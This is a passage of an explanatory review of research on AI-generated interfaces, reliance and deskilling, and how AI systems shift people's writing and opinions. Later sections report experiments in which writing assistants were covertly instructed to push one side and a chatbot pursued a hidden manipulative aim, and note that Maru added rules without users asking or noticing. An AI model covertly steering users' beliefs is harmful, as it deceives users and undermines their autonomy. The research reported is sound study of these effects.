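People who compare a generated page with an ordinary chatbot answer usually prefer the page, often by a wide margin. Leviathan and colleagues sampled 100 prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and dropped eight. For each of the remaining 92, they collected a generated page, a formatted text answer, a plain text answer, the top Google result and a page made by a hired web developer. Two raters judged each pair of results.

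Raters preferred the generated page to the formatted text by 82.8% to 13.9%, and to the top search result by 90% to 6.7%. They preferred the developer's page to the generated one in 50% of comparisons and the generated page in 35.3%, and were neutral in the rest. Leviathan and colleagues describe the generated pages as at least comparable in half of cases, which is correct, but by the same measure the developers' pages were at least comparable in about 65%.

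The developers were highly rated freelancers who each made a page for a single prompt, and the researchers encouraged them to use AI tools. So the comparison shows that a model comes fairly close to a competent person doing a quick job. It offers little evidence of how a model would compare with a team that has spent years refining its software.

In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked at what people like about these screens. Their system first plans how a user will move through the interface and how each control should respond. It then writes the code, using some ready-made parts such as maps and charts, and a language model scores the result against criteria created for that request. The system revises the interface until the score reaches 90 out of 100 or it has done five rounds.

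Chen and colleagues used 100 requests across ten subjects, all written by an AI model. They recruited 428 regular chatbot users, and three of them judged each pair of answers. The table shows the majority verdicts for the generated interface against a text chat using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Quality judged | Generated interface better | Chat better | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks | 80% | 13% | 7% |
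| Satisfaction | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| Usability | 65% | 28% | 7% |
| Fit with the request | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| Ease of learning | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Clarity of information | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| Efficiency | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| Overall | 69% | 30% | 1% |

The generated interface won by 67 percentage points on looks but only 13 on efficiency. Much of its overall lead may therefore come from looking nicer, which is a real benefit but a different one from helping people complete tasks.

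The generated interface beat a chat using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 by 84% to 12% overall, but this probably overstates its advantage. Claude had added an interactive extra to 26% of its answers, and the researchers removed these extras so that every chat answer would be text only. This may have made some of the answers look thin.

Preferences also varied by subject. People preferred the generated interface in 93.8% of cases for data analysis but only 50% for advanced machine learning, where Chen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation still works well. One person preferred the chatbot because most people already know how to use one, and found the generated interface "a somewhat complex and unfamiliar app". Mitchell and Shneiderman's re-sorted menus had the same disadvantage for newcomers. A generated interface has to be useful enough to justify giving up a familiar layout.

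Neither study tested learning or repeated use. The raters in Chen and colleagues' study judged how efficient and easy to learn each interface seemed, but the researchers did not time them on a task or ask them back the next day. Impressions of efficiency can be wrong, as they were in Findlater and McGrenere's 2004 menu experiment. A rater may also enjoy an interactive page about fractals without learning more from it than from a few good paragraphs.

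A generated tool can also give wrong results, whereas a promoted menu command works normally wherever it appears. A generated bill splitter, for example, may divide the bill incorrectly. Outright failures have become rare. Leviathan and colleagues counted output errors in 60% of the pages made by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, an older Google model, and in none made by Gemini 3 on the same prompts. But a calculator can run without errors and still use the wrong formula, and someone comparing two pages for a minute could easily miss the mistake.

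### Keeping what the user has arranged

Stability becomes a problem at the second screen. Someone looking for a flat might get a table of listings and find it useful for comparing them. When they ask a follow-up question, the model may draw a different layout.

*Maru* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this. The system keeps a list of rules describing how the user groups items, which details belong under each item, what comes first, and what the user's own terms mean. For example, the flat-hunter might group listings by neighbourhood, rank nearness to work above price, and define "affordable" as under $1,800 a month and within 20 minutes of downtown.

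Maru infers these rules from what people type and do on the screen. Dragging a listing into a new column changes a grouping rule, and sorting a list creates an ordering rule. For each new request, a language model retrieves the rules that seem relevant, chooses a layout and fills it in. Users can also open a panel to read, change or delete any rule.

Twelve people used Maru for one task and a version of it without the rules for another. That version still received a log of everything the person had done, so the two differed only in how they represented that history. People accepted or rejected each screen as it appeared.

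In the first half of a session, people accepted 74% of Maru's screens and 71% of the other version's. In the second half, they accepted 61% of Maru's and 33% of the other version's. They needed fewer attempts to get a screen they were happy with, averaging 5.6 with Maru and 7.8 without it.

Without the rules, some people pasted their earlier requests again and added new conditions. Others stopped asking for new screens and kept working in an old one. One participant asked the system to add activities to a calendar it had made earlier, and complained that "it just creates a new calendar".

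This is the best evidence so far that people suffer when a model redraws a screen they have put work into. But Maru preserves something other than spatial stability, since its layouts kept changing. Sessions with Maru averaged 2.7 kinds of layout. During one person's search for a graduate school, the screen went from a map with a list to tabs and then to collapsible headings. People still accepted most of these screens.

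So when people are still working out how to compare their options, preserving their own groupings and priorities may matter more than keeping each item in its place. The menu experiments could not have shown this, because participants picked targets from lists and had no groupings of their own. The result may not apply to someone who enters invoices all day and reaches for the same button without looking.

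Stability also caused problems. When one participant switched from comparing living costs to looking for research labs, Maru kept applying its housing groupings and orderings. The average number of active rules rose from 15 in the first quarter of a session to 102 in the last. The two people with the most rules, nearly 200 each, accepted only 33% and 50% of their screens. Maru itself caused much of the growth by adding about 24 rules with every new screen, without the user asking or noticing. Office workers had the same trouble with toolbars that opened for one task and never went away.

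People rated how in control they felt at 3.25 out of 5 with Maru and 3.00 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Users made or changed only 29 of their 838 rules in the panel. Nearly all the rest came from ordinary actions such as dragging, deleting and asking.

This gets round the lack of time that stopped people customising in Mackay's study. Maru's users could also correct the software's record of their habits, which users of Office 2000 could not do.

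Twelve people is a small sample, and Maru ran mostly on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. A late-2026 model might well leave the calendar unchanged without a separate list of rules. The 33% acceptance rate is probably too low an estimate for ChatGPT today, but people's reason for rejecting those screens should still apply whenever a model does forget.

### Adding to a page that people already have

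An AI system can also modify a familiar layout instead of replacing it. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* describes DOMSteer, a Chrome extension that changes live web pages on request. The user describes a difficulty, and DOMSteer recommends up to three changes. It can insert something new, such as an explanation beside a button, restyle an existing control to make it easier to spot, or regroup and reorder existing elements.

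DOMSteer's users can preview a change, accept it, and remove it later. The system labels everything it adds or alters so that it can undo the change without affecting the user's work. It is also designed never to remove anything from the original page, so an irrelevant control may fade but still works. This avoids the worst feature of the Office 2000 menus, which hid rarely used commands.

Users can ignore an inserted control as easily as the copied items in a split interface, but regrouping is riskier. In one example, DOMSteer moves a colour legend from the bottom of a sidebar onto the graph it explains. Newcomers will see the legend there, but experienced users will not expect it to have moved. Their main protection is that DOMSteer moves nothing until someone asks it to.

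Twelve people with little experience of two complicated data tools tried DOMSteer and a chat assistant that gave advice in a side panel. They took an average of 182 seconds per task with DOMSteer and 242 with the chat. They got 100% of the tasks right with DOMSteer and 91.7% with the chat, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The chat's advice was often sound. It told people to sort a chart of cars by fuel economy, for example, but they struggled to find the small, unlabelled icon for sorting. Some compared only the cars they could see and chose the wrong one. An explanation attached to the icon would have saved them the search.

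The researchers also let an AI agent do the same tasks alone. It was faster than people using either kind of help, but it was right only 79.2% of the time. The agent and the chat both came from ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that OpenAI has since retired, so current agents may do better.

A feature meant to make DOMSteer faster also makes it somewhat more predictable. When someone first uses it on a site, it prepares 120 pieces of help, then looks for the best match whenever the user has a problem. Composing help from scratch took nearly 12 times as long on average and scored only slightly higher when another AI model judged the results (8.96 out of 10, compared with 8.38). Because the prepared help stays the same, someone who asks about the same problem twice will probably get the same answer.

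DOMSteer helps only when the user asks, while the system in *Just-In-Time Objectives* can generate a tool before people have described a need. As a next step, DOMSteer's designers suggest offering help unprompted when a user hesitates or repeatedly clicks the same control. They would then face Horvitz's question about when to interrupt, and could repeat the Office Assistant's mistake, because someone who pauses over a chart may be stuck or just thinking about it.

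### One-off tasks and daily work

DOMSteer's results support the prediction that changes to a screen help newcomers, at least compared with advice in a side panel. For one-off tasks, the evidence about what people prefer is strong, but the evidence about everything else is weak. It also doesn't account for the time people spend waiting for the model to draw the screen, a delay the old menus did not have.

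Leviathan and colleagues' pages often took a minute or two to generate, while a text answer usually starts to appear within seconds. Showing the pages as the model wrote them cut the wait by about half. The raters never experienced this wait because the researchers had prepared the pages beforehand. Newer systems have reduced the wait, and people can start reading a GPT-6 answer in ChatGPT before the model has finished it.

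Suppose a generated tool saves 40 seconds per use compared with working from text. If the model redraws the tool, the user loses ten seconds finding their way around the new version, in addition to the wait. The table shows how the total time saved depends on the wait, with a minus sign for time lost.

| Time to generate | Used once | Saved and used ten times | Redrawn for each of ten uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
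| 60 seconds | −20 seconds | 340 seconds | −290 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 35 seconds | 395 seconds | 260 seconds |

With a slow model, a generated screen takes more time than it saves on a one-off task, contrary to the prediction. With a fast model, it saves time on a one-off task and even when the model redraws it constantly, but keeping the same tool is still better. The example assumes that the saved tool continues to suit the task. If the user's needs change often, a new version may save more time than it takes.

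So the warning about daily work applies to redrawing a screen, but a model can generate a screen once and not redraw it. For example, ChatGPT already saves the flashcards it makes to the user's library, and people can keep pages in its shared workspace, Space, and set them to update from connected apps. A page whose figures change while its layout stays the same should suit daily users well, as Sears and Shneiderman's font menus did.

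None of these four studies followed people through weeks of routine work, so the prediction that constant redrawing slows practised users remains untested for generated screens. Maru comes closest, but it measured whether people accepted a screen, not how fast they worked.

A company could test the prediction fairly cheaply with staff who handle the same kind of request every day. One group would get a generated tool that never changes, and another a new version each morning, made from the same instructions. After a month, the company would compare how long each group takes to handle routine requests. A third group, whose tool changes daily but keeps their own groupings and priorities, would show whether Maru's kind of stability is enough for people who have stopped exploring and just want to finish their work.

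## Do people come to depend on the system, and what do they lose?

Someone who has used a good tool every day for a month will be quick with it, but timing them with the tool can't show whether they could still do the job without it or would notice if it went wrong.

People who worry about dependence on AI often don't distinguish between using a system because it is usually right, accepting its output when it is wrong, and losing the skill to do without it. Someone can rely heavily on a system without losing any skill, and researchers need a different test for each of the three.

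### Reliance, overreliance and loss of skill

Reliance is using what the system offers. Researchers measure it by counting how often people take the system's output when they could have done something else, as Gajos and colleagues did with the utilisation of their toolbars. Learned reliance is the habit people form of depending on a system's selections after finding them right.

Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) classed it as misuse of automation. To measure it, experimenters give people cases with known answers, including some the system gets wrong, and count how many of the system's wrong answers people accept.

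Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Ana accepts all the right answers and eight of the ten wrong ones. Ben accepts 60 right answers and one wrong one, then works out the other 39 himself. Ana's overreliance is 80% and Ben's is 10%. But if each is right 70% of the time when working alone, Ana ends up with about 91 correct answers and Ben with about 87, after far more work. So a person with a high overreliance score wouldn't necessarily be better off using the system less.

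Loss of skill means that people do a task worse without the system than they could before they used it. To measure this, researchers have to take the system away and compare people with their own earlier performance, or with others who never had it. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a 2026 survey paper on lung medicine, restricts "deskilling" to abilities that people already had. That definition excludes beginners who never learn the skill, although they have the same problem when the system is gone.

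### Why people stop checking

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research on autopilots, simulated factories and other automatic systems. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because an operator may trust an automatic controller and still have no time to switch it on. Trust grows mainly when people use a system and see it work. As their trust grows, they check the system less often, so they miss some of the faults that would have made them trust it less.

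Someone who distrusts a system from the start avoids it and so never sees it work. Lee and See suggest that a small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one person to rely on the automation completely and another to do everything by hand.

Trust also lags behind events. In experiments on process control, operators' trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered gradually once the fault was gone. An equation with this kind of lag accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

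Having other work to do makes people worse at noticing an automatic system's failures. In experiments that Lee and See describe, people whose only job was to watch the system caught almost all its failures, but people with several tasks caught fewer. Researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with experienced pilots, and again with rarer failures.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that simple practice does not cure complacency. They also reviewed automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or follow its wrong advice. Both experts and novices show this bias, and training and instructions do not prevent it.

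Some of this neglect may be sensible. Lee and See cite an argument that people check at about the right rate if they balance the effort of checking against the chance of a failure. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *q* the chance that a check catches an error, *D* the time lost when an error gets through, and *k* the time a check takes. Ignoring the time needed to correct an error, checking is worthwhile on average when

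*e* > *k* / (*q* × *D*).

If a check takes 30 seconds and never misses, and an undetected error wastes ten minutes, checking is worthwhile only when more than 5% of outputs are wrong. A sensible person therefore checks everything from a system that is wrong 10% of the time, and no errors get through. If the system is wrong only 2% of the time, the same person checks nothing, and 20 errors get through in every 1,000 outputs. More errors go undetected with the more accurate system, but it still takes less time overall, because those errors waste an average of 12 seconds per output, while checking takes 30.

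The habit of not checking becomes dangerous when errors become more serious. If an undetected error wastes an hour, even the system that is wrong 2% of the time is worth checking, but somebody who stopped checking months ago may not realize this. Fading skill makes the problem worse by giving people even less reason to check. If a person now catches only half the errors they look for, each check is half as useful, so the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile in the first example rises from 5% to 10%.

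### Bainbridge on the operator who takes over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens in industrial plants when a computer takes over routine control and operators step in only when something goes wrong. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching the machine may have become an inexperienced one. But when the operator has to take over, something unusual has probably happened, so the job needs more skill than it normally would.

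The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, which someone taking over in an emergency cannot do.

Bainbridge also warned that an operator highly practised with computer-generated displays may be in serious trouble if those displays are unavailable in an emergency. The same could happen to someone who has only ever done a job through screens that an AI model composes.

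The most successful systems rarely need anyone to intervene, so they may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it manually, and that their successors would not have those skills.

One of Bainbridge's remedies was to give operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Lee and See report some support for it. In a flight simulation, people who took back engine monitoring from the automation for ten minutes were substantially better at noticing its later failures.

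### Endoscopists with and without AI

Bainbridge relied mostly on argument and examples, but hospitals can now supply measurements because they record what doctors find in examinations with and without AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that could become cancer, and detection software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured how often 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, during an examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards.

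The 95% confidence interval for that six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. But the doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and the season or the mix of patients may have changed.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such decline. They followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

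For the seven less experienced doctors, that share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after the AI was removed. Some of those doctors did very few examinations in the last period, and once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, the first and last periods were almost the same. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward, with no significant change.

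When Budzyń and colleagues measured how the Polish doctors did without AI, those doctors were still using it in some examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which people moved their eyes less when they had detection software. If the Polish doctors had got used to searching less widely, they may have lost a habit more than an ability.

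The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall in their rate to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had an average of 17 more months of practice by the last period than in the first, which could hide some deskilling.

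Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI stayed steady after the software was introduced.

There is little evidence that AI permanently weakens experts. One study supports the claim and two contradict it. A temporary decline among people who switch between working with and without AI is more plausible, and many people who use AI at work do switch.

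### Students and programmers learning something new

The evidence is stronger for beginners. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with AI help in mathematics lessons at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some with neither.

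Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI but scored 17% worse on a later test, as KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports. Students with the hint-giving tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The tutor withheld the answer altogether, which goes further than prompting students to think first.

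The tutor prevented the harm, but students' much greater success in practice produced no measurable gain in learning, so the practice results alone would have been misleading. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. However, the experiment covered one school and a few topics, and it used a 2023 model.

Adults who could already program did little better. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

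The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is 15% of the marks, although the paper reports 17%. The difference was statistically significant. It was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because programmers with AI typically ran into only one error during the tasks, while those without it ran into three. AI did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

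Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
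| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took less than three minutes longer than those who handed it the whole task, and they scored far higher. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own methods. Better programmers may have asked better questions, so the table doesn't prove that anyone could score 65% by copying them.

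A pilot study by Shen and Tamkin gave an unplanned measure of reliance when 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, which had stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The participants were online workers on a flat fee, which gave them good reason to finish quickly, so many of them may have used AI to save effort rather than because they couldn't manage without it.

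Both experiments tested people on material they had just encountered, so they provide evidence about learning over hours but very little about learning over a career. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of classroom studies, also reports that overdependence on chatbots can impair memory.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why nobody knows how much AI affects learning outside experiments. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but show them using skills they already have, while controlled studies can measure learning but only on a small scale. The paper does not argue that AI is already weakening learning on a large scale.

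### When is losing a skill a fair trade?

A programmer who can always ask an AI model to find the fault may not need what the quiz tested. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code for a similar reason, which was that programmers can easily fix syntax errors with a search or an AI query. Maes made a similar argument in 1997 about car owners, who can rely on mechanics.

Depending on a tool can be worthwhile even if the tool is sometimes unavailable. Suppose an assistant saves someone ten minutes a day, or 40 hours over 240 working days. Then it is unavailable for a week, and because they are out of practice, 40 hours of work takes them 60. They still save 20 hours overall.

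In that example, people lose more than they gain if the tool is unavailable for more than two weeks a year. A shorter outage can also leave them worse off, because an hour's delay in an emergency can outweigh a year of small savings. Sometimes the loss is permanent, as when OpenAI retired its Atlas browser, though people with enough notice can practise working without the tool or find a replacement.

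An unannounced change is harder to deal with because people go on trusting the system they remember. As a simple model of the inertia that Lee and See describe, suppose an update cuts an assistant's accuracy from 95% to 70%. Each time its user learns whether an answer was right, the gap between the accuracy they expect and the actual accuracy shrinks by a tenth. After checking ten answers, they still expect the assistant to be right about 79% of the time. If they check only one answer in five, reaching that point takes 50 answers. If they can never tell whether an answer was right, their trust does not fall at all.

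Lee and See give an example of misplaced trust. The automatic navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

Losing the skill is also a bad trade if the system needs a competent person to check it. The programmers who had used AI were weakest at finding faults, which is what supervising AI-written code requires. Another AI model could often do the checking, probably better than most people. Bainbridge made a related proposal in 1983, recommending automatic alarms and "even alarms on alarms", but then asked who would notice when the alarm system itself failed. A second model may also miss the same faults as the first.

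Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, people can't check its decisions one by one and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Keeping the old skill in full may then be a waste. People would still need to know enough to recognise an unacceptable result, particularly if they have to answer for it, which was Shneiderman's concern.

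### Assistants that choose what people see

A shopping or search assistant could weaken people's skills at finding things, comparing them and judging whom to believe. None of these studies tested those skills. The reasons to expect a loss are Bainbridge's general point about practice and the results for beginners, a group that may include young people who have never shopped or searched without an assistant.

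How much people lose should depend on whether the assistant shows them options or acts for them. Lee and See note that people can watch a system that gathers information even when they are not relying on it, but can watch one that acts for them only when they let it act. A shopper who sees a shortlist above the full results can occasionally compare the two and keep in practice, but cannot do either if an agent buys the sweater.

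The research predicts that the better an assistant chooses, the more choices people will hand over to it and the less they will check. Most people will benefit while conditions stay the same. Harm will appear when the assistant is withdrawn, when its owner changes how it ranks things, or when someone needs something unusual. The prediction about reliance is fairly safe, because evidence from menus, keyboards and industrial plants supports it. The prediction that people will lose skill is a reasonable bet for beginners, but little more than a guess for people who were already good at choosing.

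Researchers could test this prediction by asking people to agree to unannounced changes, then giving them shopping assistants of different quality for two months. They would then lower every assistant to the same poor standard, measure how long people took to notice, and finally have everyone shop alone for items with known faults and prices. The prediction would be wrong if the people who started with the best assistant noticed the change as quickly as everyone else and chose as well without help.

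## Can a system that adapts to people change what they believe and want?

The menu experiments could not show whether software changes what people want, because the researchers chose every item that people had to select. Interface researchers could study the question with predictive text, since people choose their own words even when a keyboard suggests the next ones. The suggestions changed what people wrote. In later experiments, AI writing assistants and social media feeds also shifted the opinions people gave when asked.

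### Keyboards that changed what people wrote

In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos asked 38 people to review restaurants on their phones. Each person first listed two above-average and two below-average experiences and gave each a star rating. They then wrote the four reviews with a keyboard that suggested three phrases at a time. The phrases leaned positive for two of the reviews and negative for the other two.

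To slant its suggestions, the software generated 400 phrases that could continue the sentence. It started with the three most likely and replaced them with phrases that sounded more like a five-star or a one-star review. A replacement had to be at least 36% as likely as the phrase it replaced, so that it still made sense. The researchers called the phrases "shortcuts" so that people would see them as a way to save time, not as advice on what to write.

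Raters scored each sentence from 0 to 2 for positive content. The average was 1.22 with positive-leaning phrases and 0.98 with negative-leaning ones. That difference was about three-quarters as large as the difference an extra star made. The amount of negative content did not differ significantly, perhaps because even the "negative" phrases were slightly positive on balance.

A keyboard can favour positive phrases without anyone intending it. In a separate test, Arnold and colleagues trained one on equal numbers of reviews at each rating from one to five stars. Raters still found the phrases it suggested for the start of sentences more positive than the reviewers' own words in 164 of 263 cases. User feedback would not have exposed the problem, because people commented more favourably on the positive-leaning phrases.

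In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) added a keyboard without suggestions, which the 2018 experiment lacked. They had 109 people write captions for 12 photographs each. The keyboard always showed suggestions for four of the captions, never showed them for another four, and showed them for the rest only when its confidence in them was fairly high. The researchers called a word predictable if the keyboard would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter. They could apply this test even to captions that people wrote without suggestions.

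Captions written without suggestions had more unpredictable words on average (6.7 versus 5.6 with constant suggestions) and were slightly longer (14.6 words versus 13.9). Arnold and colleagues think people sometimes used an easy word, such as "man" where they might have written "hitter", and sometimes skipped a word. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested and leave out "green". Saving effort does not fully explain the result, because people who only wanted to save effort would have written their shortest captions when they had to type every letter.

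People liked the suggestions. When asked which keyboard best helped them to be accurate, specific and fast, participants chose the one without suggestions in only 20 of 327 answers. The suggestions sped up most people's typing and reduced typos. But writers are unlikely to notice that they left out an adjective, just as menu users can lose track of commands they never see.

Suggestions can also change what people write about. Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) had 200 people write self-introductions with an assistant that favoured one topic, such as work or personal interests. People wrote more about the favoured topic, even after the researchers accounted for the suggestions that people had accepted directly.

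### Behaviour, belief and preference

These results are about behaviour, meaning what people do while using a system. A change in stated belief means people give a different answer when asked what they think. A lasting change in preference means they want something different and would still choose it after the system is gone. Preference shaping is a change that the system's choices cause in what a person wants, whether or not anyone intended it.

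Suppose Maya is reviewing a café she thinks is average, and she accepts a phrase her phone suggests about its friendly staff. Her behaviour has changed, and if she then gives the café four stars instead of three because of the suggestion, so has her stated belief. There is evidence that her preference has changed only if, months later, she starts going there instead of to a café she used to like better.

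In 2018, Arnold and colleagues asked people to rate each restaurant again after reviewing it. The average rating rose by 0.27 stars after positive-leaning phrases and by 0.10 after negative-leaning ones. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment showed a change in behaviour but no clear change in belief. However, 38 people are probably too few to reveal a slight change of opinion.

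### Writing assistants with an opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

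About a second and a half after the writer paused, the assistant began to suggest a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word with the Tab key. In early trials, the model tended to switch sides when a writer argued strongly against it, so the researchers also inserted a hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

Jakesch and colleagues estimate that people who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the side it favoured. People with the assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and took 11.5% entirely from it. Those who finished fastest moved furthest towards the assistant's position, but those who spent four to six minutes on the task also moved towards it.

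Their stated beliefs shifted as well. In a survey after the task, 45% of people whose assistant praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Each assistant moved the average answer by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person with the favourable assistant would be more positive than about 59% of unaided writers, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect. Researchers need roughly 400 people in each group to reliably detect a shift that small.

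Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions favored one side. Only 10% of those who agreed with that side said the suggestions were unbalanced, as did only 30% of those who disagreed. About a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

The experiment's main weakness was that Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their earlier opinions only afterwards, because they worried that people asked beforehand would feel bound by their answers. The recalled opinions also differed between the groups, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people may have remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one, which would make a change of mind harder to notice.

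*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, the second of which addressed this problem. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those whose assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided.

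In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before the task. The 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with an assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while unaided writers did not.

Most people again thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. Changing your mind after reading a good argument is often a sign of thinking well, but people who mistake a one-sided argument for a balanced one have no reason to look for the other side.

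Neither warning people about the bias before they wrote nor explaining it afterwards significantly reduced the shift. Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted* quotes the researchers as saying that real AI applications had inspired these messages. The timing of such messages may matter. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim on 488 people. Beliefs shifted 78% less when the screen pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation.

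### Why would writing change an opinion?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether new information from the assistant explained the shift. In the first experiment, they gave one group a list of the assistant's arguments to read before writing. The list had less effect than the assistant, so information alone cannot explain the whole shift.

The researchers suspect that writing one-sided text changes the writer. People may infer their opinion from what they have just written, or adjust it to avoid contradicting themselves. The arguments they worked with may also come to mind more easily when they answer the survey. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations in their experiments.

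The comparison with the list doesn't prove that the writing mattered, either. People read the list once, before they started, but the assistant presented its arguments as they were deciding what to say next. That timing could explain some of the assistant's extra influence.

Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted no suggested words. Prior agreement with the assistant is unlikely to explain this. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so the group that accepted none probably included many people who disagreed. People in this group may still have put the assistant's arguments into their own words, or they may have changed their minds just by reading them.

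People can also pick up a bias from an AI system without writing anything. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the system disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. Working with the system made their own judgements more biased.

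A rejected argument may therefore still influence the person who read it, whereas a wrong button in the toolbar experiments only wasted a moment of the user's time.

These shifts may be smaller or larger in commercial products. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately used a strongly opinionated assistant to find out what was possible, and an ordinary assistant may lean less strongly or lean differently from topic to topic. But GPT-3 and its successors up to GPT-4 are old models, and current ones could be more persuasive on either side.

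### Moving hostile posts up and down a feed

A feed affects what people read before they write anything. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered posts on X without the company's help. Their study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, appeared in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

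The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 US election campaign and had them install a browser extension. When someone opened X, a language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight.

After three days with no changes, the extension altered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did. In the other, it added hostile posts, so people saw 23% more of them than that experiment's control group did.

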